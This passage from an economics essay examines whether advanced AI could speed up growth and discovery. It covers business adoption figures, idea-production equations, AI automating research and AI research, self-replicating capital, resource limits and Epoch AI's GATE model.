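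Good methods then have to spread from one firm to another. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used more than four decades of US data. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and still grow when they have them. But trends common to all firms have pulled growth down. The think tank suggests that one cause may be that firms now copy the leading firms more slowly, which the study did not test.

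### What the adoption and performance figures can show

Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports a government estimate of just over 21 percent for the second quarter, and Fortune put the share at one in four in December 2026. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

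The share also depends on what one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. In a survey of individuals, about 41 percent reported using generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some of them presumably use it even though their employer hasn't adopted it. None of these surveys distinguishes a firm that writes an occasional email with AI from one that has rebuilt its business around it, so they are of little use for measuring organizational investment.

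Profits are a more relevant measure. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Slow reorganization could explain why the share stayed flat while AI improved fast. Other possible explanations are that AI still failed at the work that matters most to profits, or that competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers. The question covers effects of any size, so the gains at those companies could have grown even though the share did not.

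Tests of AI on real work exclude most organizational problems. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. The client has already defined the project and supplied the files, and an evaluator checks the result. Failures are therefore almost always due to limited AI ability, which better management would not fix.

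In November 2026, Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in the hand grading and two models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Choosing what matters is close to what Benzell and Brynjolfsson mean by genius, so this weakness is evidence against the idea that current models already supply it. However, the tasks come from one small organization, and its staff set a high standard.

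Together, the two tests suggest that AI's limited ability still explains much of its modest effect on business in 2026. A country of geniuses would by definition not have this limitation, but firms would still bear the costs of packaging tasks, checking results and reorganizing. Nobody can measure those costs well while AI fails at more than half of the projects that clients have already packaged for it. The evidence for an organizational bottleneck would be clearer if AI scored close to 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index for a year or two and what companies report about profits barely changed.

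## Whether AI researchers speed up discovery

Unlike a hammer, a better way of framing a house can be used by every builder at once. A researcher who finds a better method raises the output of everyone who adopts it, while an extra worker adds only one worker's output. AI workers in research might therefore raise growth even where more AI workers in offices would add little.

### A higher level of knowledge, not faster growth forever

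Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, describes discovery with one equation:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research input, A is the stock of existing ideas and ν is a constant. If λ is 1, ten times as much research finds ten times as many ideas a year. If λ is 0.5, it finds only about three times as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

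growth of ideas = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ were 1, A would drop out of the equation, and a larger research effort would raise growth permanently. The evidence suggests that φ is much lower. Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years (Moore's law) takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. For the economy as a whole, they estimated 1 − φ at 3.1, which makes φ −2.1.

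Korinek and colleagues convert the 3.1 to 2.86 for the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, with λ set to 1. They multiply 3.1 by labor's 60 percent share of income, because they measure ideas by their effect on workers' productivity rather than on TFP. Then they add 1, because they measure research by its cost, and a given budget hires fewer researchers as wages rise. At 2.86, when an economy has twice as many ideas, the same research input makes ideas grow about a seventh as fast. To keep ideas growing at their normal 1.67 percent a year, research input has to grow by 4.8 percent a year, more than twice as fast as GDP.

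Now suppose AI raises research input to ten times its ordinary path and keeps it there. The growth rate of ideas jumps tenfold, then slows as the easier discoveries run out. It returns to normal once A^2.86 is ten times its ordinary value, which means A is 10^(1/2.86) ≈ 2.24 times its ordinary value.

| Years after research rises tenfold | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas, relative to its ordinary path |
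|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 1.45 |
| 15 | 3.0% | 1.83 |
| 30 | 2.1% | 2.06 |
| In the long run | 1.67% | 2.24 |

After 15 years, the gain is almost as large as the 1.98-fold gain from ten times as much cognitive work in ordinary production once capital has adjusted. If new ideas improve the work of AI and people equally, the two gains multiply, and output reaches 3.6 times its ordinary path. With normal growth included, that is about 11 percent a year for 15 years, which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent even if no cognitive worker changes occupation. However, the capital stock would also have to grow 3.6-fold.

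Getting ten times as much research input is the difficult part, because a country of geniuses supplies only the thinking. Research takes about 3.5 percent of US GDP, so buying ten times as much of everything it uses would take 35 percent.

### The 0.6 percent in the Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues find that faster discovery hardly matters by 2030. The stock of ideas is 0.07 percent larger than without AI in their modest scenario, 0.2 percent in the substantial one and 0.6 percent in the extreme one.

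In the model, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI. The extreme scenario therefore raises both GDP and research input by 32 percent. If research input stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent above its ordinary level (1.32^(1/2.86) ≈ 1.10). Most of this gain comes after 2030, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and much of the extra GDP arrives only in 2029.

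The figure is low chiefly because the model includes so little extra research. In the model, AI helps researchers only by making the economy richer, which enlarges their budget, and it does not add a large population of AI scientists. Timing matters less than the amount of research. Even if research input had risen by the full 32 percent in mid-2026, the gain by 2030 would be only 1.7 percent, while a tenfold rise on the same date would add more than a third.

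Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound" for a different reason. In their model, new ideas make people more productive at their existing tasks but don't automate any, so the model leaves out the feedback between ideas and automation that drives Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Any gains from AI improving AI are already included in the scenarios' assumptions about what AI can do, which Korinek and colleagues chose by hand. The 0.6 percent is a reasonable estimate of what a richer economy with ordinary research budgets would discover by 2030, but it is of very little use for estimating what AI geniuses would discover.

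### What research needs besides thinking

About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries pays for people. The rest buys machines, buildings and materials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, works out what cheap machine intelligence can do when a project needs all of these. He also co-authored the 2019 chapter on AI and growth with Charles Jones.

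He treats research as a list of tasks combined with the same kind of formula that economists use for production. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it helps most. If AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks used to take a share s of the budget, then

new rate of progress / old rate = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's economy-wide version because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain scarce. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. The table also shows the effect on the stock of ideas, using the idea equation and assuming that all research follows the same pattern.

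| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of budget | Rate of progress | Ideas after 15 years | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labor tasks | 17% | 1.44 times | 1.07 | 0.5 points |
| Half of the human tasks | 33% | 2.25 times | 1.19 | 1.2 points |
| All human tasks | 67% | 9 times | 1.77 | 3.9 points |
| 90% of human tasks and all machine tasks | 93% | 225 times | 5.3 | 11.7 points |

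The rates in the top and bottom rows come from Benjamin Jones. The bottom row assumes unlimited microscopes and particle accelerators as well as unlimited thinking, which is much more than a country of geniuses would provide. In the row above it, AI does everything that research staff now do, including handling the samples, but equipment and materials cost the same as before. Discovery then adds almost 4 percentage points to growth for 15 years. That is a large gain, but growth would not reach Amodei's range without gains elsewhere.

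The share of human research work AI can take over matters more than how intelligent it is. Benjamin Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. At σ = 0.5, no level of machine productivity is enough to achieve this unless AI takes over at least about half of human research tasks. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80 percent.

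A σ of 0.5 is better supported for research than for the economy as a whole. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated σ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median was close to 0.5. But they measured how the abilities of team members combine, not how people combine with machines. If human tasks became free, progress would speed up ninefold with σ at 0.5, 4.8-fold at 0.3, and 27-fold at two thirds.

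Benjamin Jones also gives an example from economics, his own field. Inverting the matrix behind one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand. His computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced millions of times faster. One task can become almost effortless without transforming a field, but AI that took over most of an economist's other tasks could have a much larger effect.

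### Laboratories, trials and waiting

Some physical inputs to research, such as laboratory benches and electron microscopes, are ordinary capital. If thousands of AI scientists propose experiments, they will have to queue for equipment, which gives funders a reason to buy more. The shortage delays discovery by as long as it takes to build the laboratories. AI can also shorten the queue by choosing better experiments. If one experiment in ten used to produce something useful and AI raises that to two in ten, the same laboratory makes twice as many discoveries.

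Clinical trials need patients, doctors and time. Developers of a cancer drug have to find a compound that disrupts the disease without doing too much harm, then test it in cells, animals and people. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent on thinking and seven on experiments and trials. If AI made the thinking instant, development would still take seven years, only about 1.4 times as fast. But a company with more good candidates can test many of them at once, so the number of new drugs each year can rise much more than the speed of developing each one, provided enough patients enroll.

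Waiting for results delays progress more when discoveries build on each other. If researchers need the results of one seven-year study to design the next, they can complete only two studies in 15 years, however many geniuses work on each. Computer simulations might replace some of these studies, but researchers would first have to check the simulations against results from real patients.

Institutions also delay research. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that automating literature searches, hypothesis generation and data analysis is useful, but that these tasks are rarely what slows a biomedical project down. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, so a scientist who gets an idea from AI in an afternoon may still wait more than a year to test it. Funders could shorten that delay by changing their rules, so it is a weaker limit than the time a cell takes to grow or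 a disease takes to progress. Blekhman expects AI in science to follow the same pattern as computers, whose benefits came more than a decade late and only after organizations had changed how they worked.

### Biology and mathematics

Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the CRISPR method of editing genes, give the whole field new tools, and that a much larger number of talented researchers would find such tools much sooner.

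Biologists would ordinarily make the next 50 years of progress with a research effort that keeps growing. Under the idea equation, with the economy-wide numbers above, fitting that progress into ten years takes about 16 times the ordinary effort throughout. Ten years is the easiest version of the forecast, and fitting the progress into five takes 37 times the ordinary effort.

If AI takes over every human task in biology at no cost, the ninefold speedup gives about 39 years of progress in ten. If it takes over only half of them, because people still have to run the experiments and treat the patients, biology makes about 18 years of progress in ten. The lower end of Amodei's forecast becomes plausible if robots do the laboratory work and funders also double their spending, which would raise the speedup from 9 to 18 times. Without robots, about 20 years of progress in ten seems more realistic,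 unless there are many more cheap, powerful tools for biology that no one has thought of yet.

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and computers can check many proofs within hours. Benjamin Jones names pure mathematics and software design as fields where nearly all of the work is thinking and where extremely capable AI could therefore multiply progress enormously. At σ = 0.5, free thinking makes progress 400 times as fast in a field where thinking takes 95 percent of the budget, and nine times as fast where it takes two thirds.

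He argues that even superintelligent AI may speed up progress only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that progress on drugs or batteries will be fast too. Famous open problems in mathematics also come with a precise statement of what would count as a solution, which most useful research lacks. A proof adds to economic output only if someone finds a use for it.

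### When AI research speeds itself up

Research on AI itself is a special case, because its results can enlarge the research staff. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI workers or more capable ones, and some of them can look for the next algorithm. Suppose that every 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas raises research input by f percent. Growth then accelerates without outside help if

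f × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

For the whole economy, λ/(1 − φ) is 0.35. If the research budget grows with GDP, f is about 1, so f × λ/(1 − φ) stays at about 0.35 and any acceleration fades.

The ratio looks much higher for AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI training and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. If AI did all of the research and needed only chips to run on, f would also be about 1, since doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Software research would then be almost exactly on the borderline. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a qualitative assessment by the research organization Forethought, similarly gives about a 50 percent chance that this loop alone could sustain accelerating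 progress.

Forethought gives higher odds to two other feedback loops, 65 percent for one in which AI designs better chips and 80 percent for one in which AI also helps produce more of them. Both loops are slower because they depend on factories, though their feedback may be stronger.

Davidson and colleagues study how such loops work in combination. A discovery in one field can help research in another, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, the strengths of the loops are added together, and acceleration requires a total of 1. If software feedback contributes 0.6, reinvesting the earnings from better AI in chips and data has to contribute the other 0.4.

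In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which innovation adds 0.6 percent. Research input rises only with GDP in the scenarios, while better AI directly increases it in the simulation. The simulation assumes from the start that AI can do every task in software research, so the six-year figure shows how strong the feedback would be rather than when it would happen.

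### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software loop is now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more training efficiency. With a ratio of 1, that gain requires about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

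Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6, long-run progress would be about 2.5 times, or 1/(1 − 0.6), as fast as the growth of other inputs alone would allow, but it would not keep accelerating. They add that the 9 percent seems to have been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

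The margin is too narrow to be reassuring. By one estimate they cite, the efficiency of AI development rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops from 15 to about 7 percent, which the loop already passes. An error in the other direction is just as possible, because research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

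Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose developing a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, overall efficiency would only double. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as code and mathematics, without getting much better at other work in the economy.

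### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, though they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training runs. The proportions are similar at Chinese companies.

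The effect of adding researchers then depends on σ between researchers and compute. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending, the share one study found for the cost of developing models, and experimental compute accounts for the rest. With ten times as many equally good researchers and the same compute, research output rises to 1.4 times its old level if σ is 0.5, 2.2 times if it is 1, and 3 times if it is 2. If σ is 0.5, output cannot rise above 1.5 times its old level, however many researchers are added.

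In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Staff and compute replace each other easily in one version of their model, but are strong complements in another that accounts for experiments having to grow along with the best models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, or at least ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice as much of either.

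Whether AI researchers speed up discovery probably depends on the kind of research. A team can test a faster piece of code on a few chips, but a new way of training large models may work at small scale and fail at large scale. Compute is still a less rigid limit than a clinical trial, because its supply has been growing 3.3-fold a year and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need. Chips and power seem more likely to slow an acceleration in AI research than to prevent it, unless σ is very low and compute growth stalls.

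### How well AI does AI research

Direct tests of AI on AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, where the goal is to improve a measurable result, but solve few complex debugging problems. Among the studies they cite, Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earn high ratings relative to human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that AI was weak at carrying out the work and at judging what is worth trying, or research taste.

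These results are hard to compare with one another, and benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real model. If a country of geniuses ran its experiments poorly and people had to repeat them to find out which claims were true, the checking would use staff time and compute, which AI was supposed to save.

Other measures suggest larger gains from AI. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers added each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But workers are poor judges of their own productivity, and code is only one input to discovery. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomized trial that measures how much more researchers achieve with a more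 capable model.

### From ideas to output

Even if AI researchers make more discoveries, those discoveries still have to reach the firms that could use them. Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group point out that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth was weak. Bloom and his co-authors would attribute this to ideas becoming harder to find, but research by Goldschlag, Teresa Fort and others found no fall in ideas per research dollar.

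If Fort and her co-authors are right, the exponent of 1/2.86 is too low, and AI researchers would add more to knowledge than the tables above suggest. But the extra knowledge would raise growth less, because the obstacle to growth is something other than discovery. Their evidence relies partly on patents, however, and firms may be patenting smaller advances than they used to, so it does not overturn the older finding.

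Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible obstacles. Slower workforce growth has reduced the number of new firms, which often bring new ideas to market. Large companies may use political connections to keep competitors out, and one study found that market leaders have more of them and innovate less. AI workers could make it much cheaper to start a company, but they could not by themselves change a licensing rule or persuade a regulator to approve a new product.

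Even fully automating research may therefore not transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek review growth models for an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They conclude that automated research would speed up such a transformation but might not cause one by itself. In their analysis, automating production so fully that machines can build more machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

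## Growth when machines can do all the work and build more machines

In the tenfold example, output stops rising because only people can do the other work, and investment cannot increase the number of people. Robots that could do this work would change that, because firms could build as many as they could pay for, and the robots could help build more. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe such capital as able to "self-replicate".

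### Output in proportion to capital

Once machines do all the work, nearly every input is capital, so all the inputs can grow together and returns no longer diminish. A second factory with a second set of robots makes as much as the first, so doubling the capital stock doubles output. Economists call this the AK model, after its formula:

Y = A × K

K now includes the robots and chips that replace people, and A is output per unit of capital, or 1 divided by the capital-output ratio. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

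change in K = s × A × K − δ × K

growth = s/(capital-output ratio) − δ

The growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the capital stock, so growth doesn't slow as the economy gets richer. The table uses a depreciation rate of 5 percent.

| Capital-output ratio | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 50% | Net return to capital | Growth if savers respond to the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
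| 3.5 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 24% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 3.0% | 15% | 35% | 16% |
| 1.43 | 9.0% | 30% | 65% | 31% |

At the US capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 and a saving rate of 20 percent, a fully automated economy would grow more slowly than the United States does today, because the formula leaves out technical progress. Full automation removes the limit on output, but growth will be fast only if people save much more or capital becomes much more productive.

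People would have a strong reason to save more. Owners of capital receive all the income in this economy, so the net return is A − δ, several times today's 6.5 percent. In standard theory, growth settles at (net return − ρ)/θ. The last column uses a θ of 2, as in the earlier calculation of required returns, and a ρ of 2.5 percent, which is consistent with today's 6.5 percent return and 2 percent growth. People would save slightly more than half of output in all three cases.

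Real savers may respond less than that, but the owners would be rich, and rich people save a larger share of their income. People who own no capital would need support, and the taxes to pay for it would slow growth. A tax that took half of the 65 percent return would lower growth in the last row from 31 to 15 percent.

### Cheap AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth of 30 percent a year. They used a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor exponent of 0.7 and let investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital. With technology constant and little depreciation, growth exceeds 30 percent if

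cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the cost of hardware that can replace a worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for 30 percent growth. In the AK formula, if machines don't wear out, those two rates imply a capital-output ratio of only 0.67. The ratio is so low because a one-time purchase of $15,000 replaces a worker's wages year after year.

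The required saving rate depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The data center costs given earlier come to about $4,600 for each full-time worker on the medium-sized model and $46,000 on the large one. At $46,000, growth of 30 percent requires saving 44 percent of output. Depreciation of 30 percent a year would double the required saving rate in each case. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, which AI workers would need to replace manual labor.

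### How quickly machines could reproduce themselves

A calculation from 2026 includes robot bodies and much more detail about industry. It uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. For an economy with a single product, the method comes down to

growth = (1 − a − d)/b

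where a is the material that a dollar of output uses up, d is the wear on equipment, and b is the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If a is 50 cents, d is 8 cents and b is 70 cents, 42 cents remain to enlarge a capital stock of 70 cents, so the economy can grow by 60 percent a year. The full version solves the same equation for all industries at once. The answer is the fastest rate at which they can expand together when nobody consumes anything, known as the von Neumann growth rate.

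The calculation replaces people with $30,000 robots, each of which does the work of about four full-time employees by working almost continuously. An eight-chip server, with its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and does the thinking for 130 workers, which comes to about $3,300 per worker, somewhat less than for the medium-sized model. Technology otherwise stays the same.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth per year | Time to double |
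|---|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency capacity and people reinvest all output | 120% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital, and construction takes time | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Machines run 168 hours a week | 77% | 1.2 years |

In the AK formula, the 80 percent figure corresponds to a capital-output ratio of about 1.6, close to the 1.4 needed for 30 percent growth if the economy saves half its output. Capital would be this productive partly because a fast-growing economy concentrates on machinery and metals, and partly because machines would run for more hours. American mines and building sites now operate only 40 to 46 of the 168 hours in a week.

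The estimate is fairly robust to changes in its assumptions. Data from other industrial countries give similar rates. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in just over two years, even at today's operating hours. The costs of the large AI model are close to the costs in that case.

But these are growth rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has far more restaurants and offices than such an economy would, and far fewer machine-tool factories. According to a follow-up to the calculation, shifting to that mix takes several years. The shift can't start until robots can do essentially all physical work, and the input-output tables contain no information about when that will be.

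### Chips and lead times

Readers' main objection to the calculation concerns advanced chips. Chip factories are complicated and slow to build, and one reader doubted that more spending would let the industry double every year. The reply was that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can start out larger. But the calculation does not separate the most advanced chips from other semiconductors, so it can't settle the question.

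AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, much faster than a yearly doubling. But AI started out using a small share of the output of the world's chip factories, and that share can't keep rising forever. If chips are essential and their supply grows by only 30 percent a year, an economy that has run out of other ways to save compute can't grow much faster than that.

Long construction times do less damage than one might expect. If new capital enters service after an average wait of τ years, the one-product growth rate solves

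g × e^(g × τ) = g₀

where g₀ is the rate without any wait. Starting from the 120 percent in the table, a one-year wait for every piece of capital lowers growth to 63 percent a year and a three-year wait lowers it to 36 percent. It takes a wait of 22 years to bring growth down to 10 percent. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, which is one to two years for most factories. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days.

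High returns would also change what investors build. At a return of 65 percent a year, a plant that is paid for at the start and takes three years to open must be worth 4.5 times its cost when it opens. Investors would favor simple factories that open quickly, and slow projects such as nuclear power stations would have trouble raising money.

### Land, minerals and energy

Robots cannot make more land or sunlight, so both could eventually limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu compare current use with the amount available on Earth. Sunlight delivers about 1,100 times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. An economy growing 30 percent a year with no gains in efficiency would cover all the habitable land after 16 years and use all the sunlight after 27. Farms need much of that land, so the economy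 would run out of room sooner. These limits would eventually stop explosive growth, but they would not prevent it from starting.

Scarce land can slow growth before it runs out. Suppose land and other fixed inputs earn 5 percent of income:

Y = A × K^0.95 × F^0.05

where F never changes. Output per unit of capital now falls by about 11 percent each time the capital stock grows tenfold. In the AK case with 30 percent growth, the rate drops to 26 percent after a tenfold increase in capital and to 23 percent after a hundredfold increase. If fixed inputs earn 10 percent of income, it drops to 17 percent after a hundredfold increase. TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year would be enough to offset the 5 percent case completely. The slowdown would be sharper if σ between land and capital is well below 1, since a growing share of income would then go to landowners.

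Copper is the mineral that needs the most attention. Miners now work ore that contains about 0.5 percent copper. According to the input-output calculation, an economy ten times as large would push them to ore with about 0.15 percent, which takes 3.3 times as much mining capital per ton. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least 100 times as much energy. Aluminum is plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring. Depletion of metal ores therefore lowers the growth rate by only about two percentage points over the first several doublings.

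Oil is more of a problem, because building a capital stock four times today's size with current methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. The economy would have to switch to electricity from solar or nuclear power, which takes more capital than burning fossil fuels. The second row of the table allows for this by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need.

### Ideas and data

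So many new researchers would also improve technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) bases its case for acceleration on the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth sped up. In the late 19th century, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. Growth in the leading economies has been steady since. AI workers would restore the link between output and new ideas because firms can turn output directly into more of these workers.

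Some reviewers of Davidson's report were not convinced by the historical argument. One pointed out that although growth may have risen a hundredfold, from 0.03 to 3 percent a year, this is an increase of only 3 percentage points. A jump of nearly 30 points has no precedent. In Asterisk's debate, Besiroglu answered that acceleration on this scale has been something of a historical norm, since farming and industry both caused it. These two cases show that growth can change dramatically, but they are too few to establish how likely another such change is.

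Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument into a formula. When output doubles, firms can double the capital stock, which multiplies output by 2^β, and double research, which eventually multiplies it by 2^0.32, or 1.25. The exponent 0.32 comes from Nick Bloom and his co-authors' estimate of how fast ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 1, as in the AK model, doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2.5, so each round of growth is faster than the last. Growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, so it can accelerate even if land and other fixed inputs keep β well below 1.

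The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the AK model requires β to be exactly 1. If β is even slightly lower, returns diminish and growth from capital alone eventually fades. If it is higher, growth accelerates without limit. This is true, but the fading can take a very long time. With β at 0.9, the economy in the example above still grows by 17 percent a year after its capital stock has expanded a hundredfold.

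The same article expects the return to research to gradually fall toward zero unless there is a major breakthrough, and argues that increasing returns in one industry may not extend to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but once people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, better pizza ovens don't help. This is a good reason to doubt that 0.32 will hold far beyond past experience. It matters less for the input-output calculation, which doesn't assume any new ideas.

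Data can form a similar loop. Working robots produce records of what succeeded and what failed, and developers use these to train better robots. Suppose output is K^0.7 × D^0.5, where K is capital and D is useful data. Doubling capital alone raises output by 62 percent and doubling data alone raises it by 41 percent, so neither could sustain growth alone. Doubling both raises output 2.3-fold. If capital and data each grow in proportion to output, growth accelerates, even though returns to each are diminishing. If the exponent on data is 0.2, doubling both raises output only 1.9-fold and growth slows. Which case applies depends on how much a robot can still learn from its millionth hour of folding laundry, which is probably much less than from one of the first thousand.

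### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and found none decisive. They still put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, and they warn against high confidence.

They expect governments to regulate AI about as imperfectly as nuclear weapons, because AI offers a military advantage. As a precedent, they cite England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded and the government repealed by the 1840s. But that ban was meant to stop foreigners from using the machines. Rules on who may practice medicine or approve a building are a closer comparison for much of what AI workers would do, because they apply at home and have lasted for decades.

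Slow automation is a more serious objection. If output rises 10,000-fold but takes 80 years, growth averages 12 percent a year and need never reach 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay between AI's first large effects and full automation. They add that growth would be fastest near the end, as the last scarce tasks are automated. Unreliable AI could have the same effect. If people must still do a quarter of all tasks because they can't trust AI with them, and σ is one third, unlimited AI on the other tasks raises output eightfold. Spread over 15 years, that is still growth of 15 percent a year.

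Many of the objections therefore rule out 30 percent growth more easily than 10 percent. For Amodei's range, the date when machines can do most of the work matters more than whether growth is strictly explosive.

### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, adds AI development to a standard growth model. Investment in chips and research lets AI do more tasks and supplies more AI workers for each task. The extra output pays for more chips. A hypothetical planner makes these decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

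Growth can exceed 20 percent once AI automates 30 percent of tasks because, in the model, AI is taking over more tasks very quickly at that point. Automating 30 percent of tasks would not sustain such growth by itself. At the default σ between tasks of about 0.6, unlimited AI work on those tasks raises the economy's total labor input at most 2.5-fold if displaced workers move to other tasks, and 1.7-fold if they don't. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would use up a 2.5-fold gain in five years.

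Automation is fast in the model because the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and more than 30 times what the five largest US spenders plan for 2026. The default settings also give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI suggests that investors may be far too cautious, but the gap between the model's investment and actual investment is so large that the model probably leaves out something investors know about. For example, it doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks, so robots pose no special difficulty.

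Expanding quickly does cost more in the model. If a firm wants to add new capital I to a stock K, it has to spend

I + a × I²/(2K)

where a is a number of years. With a at 2, enlarging the stock by 10 percent costs 10 percent more than the normal price of the equipment, and enlarging it by 30 percent costs 30 percent more. In the AK example with 30 percent growth, this lowers the rate to about 22 percent. These costs slow growth but never block it, because a firm that pays enough can have any amount of equipment at once. A transformer with a three-year waiting list is a different kind of obstacle.

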